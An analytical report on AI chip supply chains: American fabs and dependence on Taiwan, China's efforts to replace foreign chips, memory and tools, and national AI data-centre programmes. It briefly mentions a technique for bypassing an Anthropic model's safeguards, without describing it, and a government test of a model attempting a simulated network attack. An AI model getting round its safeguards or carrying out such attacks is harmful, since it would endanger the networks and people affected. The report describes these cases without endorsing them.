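Noahpinion made the optimists' case just after the first fab started volume production. All five of the world's leading makers of advanced logic and memory chips were building in the United States, and no other economy had more than two of them. The post quotes a forecast by the government's CHIPS office that America would make at least 20 per cent of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030, up from none in 2022. It also quotes *The Economist*, which expected America to have 28 per cent of capacity for chips below 10 nanometres by 2032. Much of what has happened since supports the optimists. TSMC has raised its commitment by another 200 billion dollars, and AMD (2026) has tested its current server processors in Arizona and plans to make their successors there.

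The same post also cites solar as a success because American module factories could meet nearly all domestic demand. But those factories relied on imported cells and wafers, so their capacity was a poor measure of dependence. Chips are a better example of success than the post's comparison with solar suggests, because the American chip plants do the difficult fabrication themselves, though they lack some later steps.

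Domino Theory, which reported Young's remarks, calls the first American Blackwell wafers only a partial milestone for this reason. Young also questions TSMC's motive, saying that it went to Japan and Germany more for the market but was mainly forced to go to the United States. If he is right, the company might slow down once the pressure eases. Wei points to strong demand from American customers, though a company negotiating over tariffs would be expected to say that anyway. The margins support Wei, because a fab that is already built and profitable is hard to abandon, but they are weaker evidence about fabs that are only planned.

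Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics arises because they are asking different questions. It is now clear that advanced factories can work in the United States, as optimists argue, but the country can't make an AI accelerator on its own, which is the sceptics' concern. Neither fact shows how much would be lost if supply from Taiwan stopped.

### If Taiwan were cut off

If the United States lost Taiwan as a supplier in 2026, as in an N-1 test, the AI chip supply chain would fail at packaging. The Arizona fab could keep making 4-nanometre dies, which would be plentiful if Apple gave up its place. Samsung could keep making chips in South Korea, and Intel in the United States. Korean memory would keep arriving, except for the newest stacks, which need a base chip from TSMC. But companies other than TSMC could meet only about a tenth of packaging demand at first, and some of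 that capacity would go to other countries.

Ordinary chips would be less affected, because phone and laptop processors can use simpler packaging that companies offer in several Asian countries. Arizona's output would therefore still be worth a good deal. Existing data centres would keep running, but the supply of new accelerators would drop to a tenth or less once the stocks outside Taiwan ran out.

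Accelerators took only a small share of the world's advanced logic output in 2025, though that share is growing quickly. If the planned plants open on time and the CHIPS office's forecast that the United States will make 20 per cent of that output by 2030 proves right, American fabs might be able to meet a large part of American demand for accelerator dies, provided phone makers gave up some of their capacity. Packaging and memory would then limit supply. Amkor and TSMC haven't said how many accelerators they will be able to package in Arizona. A fair guess seems to be that a supply chain without Taiwan could meet a tenth to a quarter of American demand in 2030, but the share could be near zero if the packaging plants open late.

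Even a small domestic share helps more than it seems to, because it speeds recovery. The earlier estimate for losing leading-edge fabrication was 39 months of lost output, assuming that other companies could cover a tenth of demand and that replacement took four years. If plants in Arizona covered a fifth and their trained crews could bring new lines into service in two years, the loss would be $0.8 \times 24 - 4 \approx 15$ months. Most of the improvement comes from the shorter replacement time. Replacing capacity that quickly requires people in the United States who have already started up a fab, so it depends on how many of Arizona's staff are trained by 2030.

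This estimate assumes that TSMC's Arizona fabs could work normally without Taiwan, but they may not. Most of the company's process engineers, suppliers and central support are there, and TSMC has never had to run an overseas fab without them. A fab using an established process could probably continue for months, but moving to the next process or fixing a sudden fall in yield would be much harder.

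## How far has China replaced foreign inputs in its AI chips?

China is trying to build the whole AI chip supply chain itself because export controls keep it from buying the best accelerators, memory and chip-making machines. The United States, by contrast, is adding missing stages to a chain that otherwise runs mostly through its allies. Chinese companies now design accelerators, make the dies and package them. But about two-fifths of the computing power that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, produces in 2026 will come from chips with foreign memory, and Chinese fabs still depend on foreign machines.

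### How much computing power Huawei makes

Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI measures output in "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100. It estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators, equal to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but with less than 4 per cent of the total computing power.

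In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire reached similar shares with different assumptions. McGuire wants to keep the export controls, so the high case deliberately favours Huawei.

| Estimate | Year | Huawei chips | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case | 2025 | 800,000 | 5% |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
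| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 2026 | 1.5 million | just under 4% |
| McGuire, high case | 2027 | 4 million | 2% |
| McGuire, middle case | 2027 | 2 million | 1% |

The chip counts have been much less reliable than the shares. In mid-2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. The market researcher IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped, according to Tom's Hardware, so McGuire's high case was about right. Much of the excess over the forecasts probably came from foreign parts, since TSMC had made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls.

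Huawei accounted for about half of the 1.65 million Chinese accelerators that IDC counted in 2025. Cambricon, a smaller rival, wants to deliver 500,000 in 2026, with low yields and scarce memory as the main obstacles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Adding the other designers might raise China's computing power, as a share of Nvidia's, by a few percentage points.

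Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Despite the earlier schedule, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, up from about 7 times now.

### Stockpiled, smuggled and Chinese-made parts

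Epoch AI based its 2026 figure on how much memory Huawei could get from each source and which chip each kind would fit. The last column of the table is calculated from the chips' peak speeds.

| Chip | Memory | Chips made | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
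| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and their computing power is about half a per cent of Nvidia's. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before an American ban took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Many of the 910C's logic dies are also foreign, and came from TSMC. Epoch AI's smuggling figures are little more than a guess based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Asian distributors.

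Huawei replaced a foreign input in the 950PR by changing the chip's design. The 950PR's memory is cheaper and easier to get than high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but supplies data at less than half the speed of the 950DT's. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for the stage in which an AI model reads a user's request, which needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little data from memory. Writing the answer needs far more data from memory, so Huawei keeps the scarce HBM for chips that do that work.

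If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Even if it smuggled in ten times that much memory, which would cost over 40 billion dollars, it would reach only about 11 per cent. Measured by how fast the chips can move data to and from memory, which limits many AI tasks more than arithmetic does, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

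### Printing fine patterns without EUV

ASML can sell China's leading foundry, SMIC, only older lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. One exposure can print lines about 80 nanometres apart, centre to centre. SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, has features only 32 nanometres apart.

Multiple patterning closes the gap. The fab first prints a row of ridges 128 nanometres apart and coats them with a thin film. It etches the film away everywhere except on the two sides of each ridge, then removes the ridge itself. Each ridge leaves behind two thin walls, so the spacing halves to 64 nanometres. The fab then uses those walls as the ridges for a second round. If the first exposure has a spacing $P$, the spacing after $k$ rounds is

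$$p = \frac{P}{2^k},$$

which gives $128/2^2 = 32$ nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, inferred these steps by cutting up a Huawei phone chip, the Kirin 9030, and examining the cross-sections under an electron microscope. They found about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than in TSMC's N6 process, which uses some EUV. But the process that TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips packs in about twice as many.

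SMIC needs extra steps to reach this density. Every round adds deposition and etching, and the fab has to make further exposures to cut the long parallel lines into separate pieces. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished chip, against about three on similar TSMC processes, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*. Every step must also line up with the ones before it. If 40 extra steps each spoiled half a per cent of the dies, the fab would lose 18 per cent of them. Tom's Hardware warns that yield can fall much more abruptly in the wiring layers once the errors exceed what the design tolerates.

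SMIC does not publish its yields. Epoch AI assumes that 70 per cent of Huawei's phone chips work. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre accelerator dies would work. Low yields on large dies probably explain why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in the 950. By the yield formula used earlier, about 18 per cent of the 910C's dies would work and 35 per cent of the 950's. Each 950 would then need less than a third as much wafer as a 910C, and about half as much for each unit of computing power.

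Forecasts of Huawei's output differ widely, mainly because yields are uncertain. Goujon and colleagues calculate that China could make enough dies for 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 if yields are poor and a quarter of its 7-nanometre capacity goes to them. With a 50 per cent yield and half the capacity, it could make enough for more than 6 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own fabs. So China probably has enough dies, and memory is the scarce part.

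Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC's next process could match the density of TSMC's N5, which went into volume production in 2020. But SMIC would have to use quadruple patterning on more layers, and they expect each further step to cost more and leave less room for error.

### Memory

Only a few Chinese companies make HBM, and the most important is CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary memory chips. In *CXMT to start AI memory production*, Popa (2026) cites a Reuters report that CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, by the end of December 2026. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips were usable, compared with around 70 per cent at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's chips performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

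CXMT may be closer to SK Hynix than these yields suggest. If the losses all came from stacking 12 layers, CXMT's 25 per cent yield would mean that 89 per cent of layers succeed, and SK Hynix's 70 per cent would mean 97 per cent. But the gap in yield greatly reduces CXMT's output. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to be using 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 two years later. At a 25 per cent yield, 30,000 wafers would give about as much usable memory as 11,000 at SK Hynix's yield.

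CXMT is going ahead because its customers, Chinese accelerator makers, can't get enough memory to raise output. Foreign HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. In September, Huawei, Cambricon and two other companies raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 per cent.

Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume on 25 November. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 therefore looks too high, unless Huawei's supplier is a Chinese company with more capacity than outsiders know about.

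### Machines, materials and design software

A die that SMIC makes in Shanghai is counted as Chinese in trade statistics, but most of the machines used to make it are foreign. Goujon and colleagues estimate that foreign companies still have about three-quarters of the Chinese market for chip-making equipment. These companies also service the machines they have sold, and without that service the machines at SMIC and CXMT would wear out over time.

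Sales of the five largest Chinese toolmakers grew by 36 per cent a year from the second quarter of 2024, while the five leading foreign firms' sales in China fell by 3 per cent a year. If the whole market followed those rates, Chinese companies would overtake foreign ones in a little over three years, but it will probably take longer because chipmakers replace the easiest machines first. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, makes tools for nearly every step except lithography, and in late 2025 it passed Japan's Tokyo Electron and America's KLA in sales within China. YMTC, which makes storage chips, reportedly gets more than half of its tools from Chinese suppliers. Its chips depend mainly on etching and deposition, where Naura and its rival AMEC are strongest, and need little advanced lithography.

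Epoch AI does not expect Chinese companies to produce advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. It also reported that nearly two decades passed between ASML's first working EUV prototype and the first commercial chips made with the technology.

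Among materials, China's reliance on Japanese photoresist is a particular weakness, because each additional exposure in multiple patterning needs a fresh coat.

Huawei has replaced design software more successfully than any other foreign input. Although the United States has cut the company off from the leading American programs, it has released several phone chips designed with Chinese tools. However, Ahmad and Wagner found only one set of standard circuit blocks in the Kirin 9030, whereas TSMC's N6 offers designers a compact set and a faster one. They think SMIC's small customer base and limited Chinese design software explain the difference.

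### Money and rules

The state is paying for much of this. Its latest national chip fund, Big Fund III, has $47.5 billion. CXMT also raised money by listing its shares in July 2026, while the worldwide memory shortage was increasing its revenue.

Officials also create demand for Chinese suppliers. The industry ministry has added Huawei's and Cambricon's chips to its list of products approved for public purchasing, according to *China AI Chips*, a page by the consultancy ChoZan. Tom's Hardware reports that the government is pushing data centres to buy domestic chips and has told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials expected chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half of the new equipment from Chinese suppliers, under an unpublished rule.

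The government also directed SMIC to license its two newest processes to another foundry, Hua Hong, which SMIC would not have chosen to do, according to Ahmad and Wagner. A sanction or an accident at SMIC alone would then do less damage.

These rules have changed the Chinese market quickly. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimates that domestic suppliers met 17 per cent of China's demand for AI chips in 2023 and will meet 55 per cent by 2027, according to Forkast. Huawei's Eric Xu says the company's Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese companies to take nearly all of the market.

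Market share is a poor measure of self-sufficiency when the government is keeping a competitor out. China bought about 4 million accelerators in 2025, of which 1.65 million were Chinese and 2.2 million came from Nvidia. Without the Nvidia chips, the Chinese share would have risen from 41 to 92 per cent with no increase in Chinese chip sales, and the country would have had much less computing power.

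### What Chinese AI companies use

Chinese AI companies still want Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek, for example, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The problem was largely software. Programmers have used Nvidia's CUDA tools for many years, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature.

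Huawei's position is improving, especially for running finished models, which is easier than training new ones. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips already run some popular models and have begun to power training. More use should also improve the chips' software, since AI companies that use them heavily find faults for Huawei to fix.

Chinese companies that can't buy enough Nvidia chips can rent them. Even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60 per cent to China's own computing power, according to King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026). The size of China's own computing power is very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion ChinaTalk analysis, which worked backwards from what Chinese models need, reached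 the same figure but gave a minimum of 558,000.

### China's own solar path

Several of the conditions that helped Chinese solar companies now apply to chips. The polysilicon shortage of the 2000s allowed Chinese producers to sell material that was less pure and more expensive than imports. CXMT can likewise sell memory that is slower and more expensive than SK Hynix's, because export controls have left its customers with few alternatives. The companies moving into the difficult stages of production are Chinese-owned, as they were in solar, and the state is willing to finance them for a long time.

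Chinese chip makers also have a large and growing home market, which solar companies lacked at first, and Huawei can't yet meet demand there. It is exploring sales in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the best machines, as the country's solar manufacturers could. Suntech and its rivals could order a complete production line from Germany, learn to run it cheaply, and leave replacing the machines with Chinese ones until last. SMIC and CXMT did the same with older equipment and reached 7-nanometre chips and good ordinary memory. To go further, Chinese companies have to invent the machines while learning to use them.

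Huawei's long-term plan relies on a production step for which it can still buy foreign equipment. From 2030 it intends to stack two layers of logic in its Ascend chips, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without printing them smaller. The key step is hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two chips directly, and export controls do not cover most of the machines for it. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of these machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter.

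Huawei is starting with phone chips. It reports that its first folded one, in 2026, packs 54 per cent more transistors into the same area and uses 41 per cent less power. Accelerators will be much harder because their dies are very large and both layers have to work. If 12 per cent of those dies are good and Huawei bonds them without testing them first, only about 1 per cent of the pairs will work. Smaller dies and better yields would help a lot, but Nvidia is expected to ship its own stacked chips in 2028, made with a process that SMIC can't match.

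## What does a country gain by hosting AI data centres built with foreign chips?

Most governments outside the United States and China buy finished accelerators, usually designed in the United States and made in Taiwan, and run them in data centres on their own territory. *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* (Ceccarelli, 2026), a presentation for the European Commission, puts the EU's dependence on foreign AI hardware at about 100 per cent.

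The companies that build these data centres are often foreign too. About 70 per cent of the sovereign AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites these figures and the think tank's conclusion that a national data centre mostly moves a country's exposure from one part of the American supply chain to another.

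### Four programmes

The United Arab Emirates has one of the largest plans. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a campus in Abu Dhabi whose computers will draw 5 GW of power. The first phase, Stargate UAE, will cost 30 billion dollars and have 1 GW of capacity, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project, and its partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. In return for Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States.

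Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that by early December G42's construction company had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW and was starting to commission them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that 100,000 accelerators need 130 to 180 MW, so the two buildings could hold roughly 110,000 to 150,000 of them.

The campus has also become a military target. During the war that began in February 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Iran's armed forces published a video warning that Stargate UAE could be next. The Straits Times reports that Emirati officials now expect to spread the later phases over several sites and are considering building some of them underground. G42 says work is going as planned. A government that has put its machines in one place cannot switch to another region after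 an attack, as a customer renting computing power abroad can.

Humain, a company backed by the state's Public Investment Fund, runs Saudi Arabia's programme. Woodward and Rogoyski put its plans at more than 100 billion dollars and 2.2 GW. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026 that Humain now wanted more than 6 GW and was trying to raise a first 2.5 billion dollars from investors. At the Emirati price of 30 billion dollars per gigawatt, 2.5 billion dollars would pay for about 80 MW. Humain says it is on schedule despite the war.

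Saudi Arabia has also accepted American conditions on its use of the technology. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting rules. Each allocation is about a quarter to a third of what the first two Emirati buildings could hold, so both countries will need repeated American approval as they expand.

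The European Union is further behind. In July 2026 it invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories". According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), four of the sites must have at least 75,000 accelerators each and the other three at least 100,000 each, for a minimum of 600,000 if all seven are built. Woodward and Rogoyski put a single American data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at about 550,000.

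The EU's seven planned AI gigafactories will still use chips from America, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). Their headline budget is 30 billion euros, with about 10 billion from governments and the rest from private investors. Only about 1 billion euros of EU money is certain, and member states have to at least match it. If they match it exactly, each site would get less than 300 million euros, about 6 per cent of the 4 to 5 billion that the Commission expects it to cost. Most of the remaining public money depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

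Private consortia will own and run the sites, and governments will buy computing time from them instead of paying for construction (Open Future, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories*, 2026). EuroHPC JU expected the sites to open within 18 months of selection in early 2027 (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). But the organisers have since extended one of the two bidding deadlines to 4 February 2027 because some member states had not approved their share of the money (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). No site is likely to open before the second half of 2028.

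In an August 2025 trade deal with the United States, the EU said it planned to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt security rules in line with American ones. Washington would then "endeavor to facilitate" the exports, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that these terms are uneven, since Europe makes a promise and the United States only offers to try.

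India has spent much less and relies on private companies. Its IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024 with a budget of about 1.2 billion dollars, subsidises the rent that researchers and start-ups pay for accelerators in Indian companies' data centres. By late 2025 the scheme covered about 38,000 processors, mostly Nvidia's. India did not negotiate a deal like the Emirati one, but it still depends on American rules. A US regulation of January 2025 would have capped the computing power that India and most other countries could import, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the use of the Indian programme's models its main achievement. Sarvam, an Indian company, trains models on Indian languages, and health and education services use them.

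Britain and Canada also have smaller public programmes. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened at the University of Bristol in 2025, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. Canada has set aside 2 billion Canadian dollars for its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy.

### Attempts to make the chips

Japan is trying to move further up the supply chain through Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido. The government has invested 250 billion yen (about 1.7 billion dollars at 150 yen to the dollar) and plans subsidies of more than 900 billion yen over two years, according to the price-reporting agency Argus Media. Rapidus still needs around 1 trillion yen in private equity and more than 2 trillion in other private funding. It aims to start mass production in the financial year that begins in April 2027 and advanced packaging a year later.

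Rapidus has an EUV machine running, and its 2-nanometre prototype transistors behaved as expected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. But no large customer has committed. The company plans to start with 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 a month a year later, DIGITIMES reports. At that later capacity, if it made nothing else, Rapidus could supply about 4 million large two-die accelerators a year at TSMC's yields, or under a million at the poor yield in the earlier example. Either would be a large supply for one country. However, Rapidus has never produced chips in volume, and a customer would have to redesign its chip for an untested factory.

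If Rapidus succeeds, Japan would depend less on Taiwan for the dies and later for the packaging. Japan would still need ASML's machines and high-bandwidth memory from companies such as SK Hynix. It has some protection that the Gulf states lack, because other countries' chip makers rely on its photoresists and packaging materials.

Europe's first chip law aimed to raise the EU's share of world chip production to 20 per cent by 2030. It has brought in 52 billion euros of investment, but the share is still only about 10.5 per cent, and the EU gets nearly all its most advanced chips from the United States and Asia, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. Intel dropped plans for a 30 billion euro plant in Magdeburg, Germany. The Commission official Pierre Chastanet told Science|Business that the world market had doubled and Europe had kept its share. By his account, European production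 has also roughly doubled, which is an achievement, but hardly any of the growth was in the chips that AI needs.

The Commission proposed a second law, the Chips Act 2.0, in June 2026. It hopes for 120 billion euros of public and private investment by 2035, and the plan includes a 30 billion euro foundry for 3-nanometre AI chips, according to TechInsights' *Chips Act 2.0* (2026). TSMC's 265 billion dollars for 12 plants in Arizona is about 22 billion each, so 30 billion euros might pay for one or two factories. The proposal also tries to increase demand for European chips, and *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority* (van Gerven, 2026) calls this a key new feature. Increasing demand addresses the lack of assured buyers, which is a difficulty for Rapidus and kept investors away from American solar wafer plants.

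### What the host controls

A country's law applies to data centres on its soil. Its courts can order an inspection, its regulators can set rules for how the operator treats personal data, and its government could seize the machines in an emergency. But privacy depends at least as much on who runs the servers as on where they are, because foreign law may still apply if the operator is foreign. The American CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, lets US authorities compel a company subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data it stores abroad.

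Hosting can also give a government priority when computing power is scarce, but only if the contract or the law provides for it. The EU will buy computing time worth up to 17 per cent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and member states will at least match that. If they only match it, about two-thirds of the cost must come from other customers. The tender allows these to include the large American cloud companies, and Open Future quotes it as saying that the services they run there "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". A site could meet the EU's rules while American companies used much of its capacity to serve their own customers.

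Skills are a smaller gain. Local staff learn how to keep tens of thousands of processors working together and how to adapt models to local needs. They don't learn to make the hardware, much as Hungary learned little about the harder stages of battery production from the plants it hosted.

The most valuable protection is that the machines keep running if the supplier stops selling. Suppose a tenth of the accelerators fail each year and the owner cannot replace them. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better methods halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability about every eight months. If researchers keep publishing those methods, then after $t$ years the data centre could train such a model

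$$0.9^{t} \times 2^{12t/8}$$

times as fast as at the start. After three years that is about 16 times as fast, even though more than a quarter of the chips are gone. But the cost of the largest training runs has been growing about 2.4 times a year, or 14-fold in three years. A data centre cut off from new chips would get steadily better at what AI could already do and fall steadily further behind the leading companies.

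The host would still depend on foreign companies for the following:

| What the host needs | Usual supplier | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement chips | Nvidia, whose chips TSMC makes | Capacity shrinks a little each year |
| Software updates | Nvidia and the server or cloud company | Installed models keep running, but security flaws stay open and some new models may not work |
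| Servicing | Server makers and cooling companies | Broken racks stay off, and a cooling failure can stop a whole hall |
| The best AI models | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Users lose access at once |

Only the last of these has had a real test.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model, and that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone.

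Businesses that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the order applied to Anthropic and the platforms could not bypass it (Woodward and Rogoyski). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and replied that the technique had found only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. On 26 June the government let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. DW reported that in the meantime the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

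A local data centre would not have kept Fable 5 running. Anthropic does not hand out the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so customers have no copy to run. The order also restricted access by the user's nationality, not the server's location, so Anthropic would have had to switch Fable off even if it had been running in a data centre in Paris.

With local machines, a government could have run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. This would have helped little in June, because foreign customers could still use Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 over the internet, and those were probably better than the open models of the time. If these substitutes did 80 per cent as well as Fable 5, the earlier formula for lost output gives a loss of only about $0.2 \times 19 \approx 4$ days of work over the 19 days without it. Still, nobody knew on 12 June that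 the order would last only 19 days, and companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had to stop partway through tasks.

Local machines would matter far more if Washington withdrew every American model from a country, or closed American clouds to it. The best fallback would now probably be a Chinese model. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would just fit in the memory of ten of Nvidia's GB300-generation processors. A rack of 72 has enough spare memory to serve many users. A government therefore needs only a few racks, not a gigawatt campus, to keep essential services going. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of such a system at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

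The fallback would be weaker, though how much depends on the task. In a joint test by British and American government institutes, Kimi K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It finished the attack once in ten tries, compared with six or seven times for the American models. A country would be at a disadvantage if its attackers had the best models and its defenders had only Kimi K3.

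Open models carry a political risk too. The Chinese government could stop its companies from releasing new ones, and in July there were reports that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store copies of the weights they have lawfully obtained. No government can switch off a stored copy remotely, although the copy will slowly fall behind newer models.

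American companies may lose customers over the episode. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. CEPA found that European and Asian buyers were looking for less erratic suppliers, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that many would turn to China. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with America's power to deny others its GPS signals. That possibility was enough for Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

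### Sovereignty as a product

Some critics think companies have taken over the idea of sovereignty and now sell it to governments as a product. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, point to the "sovereign" AI factories, clouds and language models now on the market. In 2024, Nvidia showed investors a world map of its sovereign AI projects. Yew and colleagues warn that if the seller decides what counts as sovereign, a government may believe it has become independent when it has only bought more from the same American firms.

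Yew and colleagues compare hosting such data centres to the oil concessions of the twentieth century, which gave British and American companies exclusive rights over land in the Middle East. The foreign company controlled the industry, while the host government could claim to be modernising its economy. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, since the oil companies came to buy oil and AI companies come to sell.

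A country that hosts AI data centres built with foreign chips is probably in a weaker position than an oil producer. When Middle Eastern governments nationalised their oil fields in the 1970s, they kept an asset that the rest of the world needed for decades. A government that seized a data centre would get chips that lose most of their value within a few years, and it would probably not be allowed to buy the next generation.

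The Gulf states can offer AI companies land and electricity without a long wait. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, considers the Gulf's readiness to build big and fast rare and valuable to the United States. It also says these deals tie the Gulf more closely to American technology and direct Gulf money into the American AI industry. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) is much harsher, describing the Trump administration's policy there as a mixture of self-enrichment and an effort to secure the dominance of American firms.

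### The case for partial control

Defenders of these programmes don't usually claim that they make a country independent. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that hardly anyone can train models at the level of the leading companies. They argue that governments should aim to control the running of models, because most of the economic value and nearly all of the legal exposure lie there. They think a modest local system, a few models adapted to national languages, and people able to test them are worth having even if the chips are foreign.

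The argument is convincing for a hospital system or a tax office that has to keep running during a diplomatic quarrel. It is weaker for a 5 GW campus or seven gigafactories, which need another reason, such as attracting business or training large models. The EU's programme has both aims, so its success will depend heavily on whether European companies want that much computing power.

Countries could also get better terms by buying together. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, argues that unless Europe becomes more united, promises made to avoid American tariffs and export controls will keep shaping its AI policy. Eighteen member states have signed up to buy gigafactory time jointly, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

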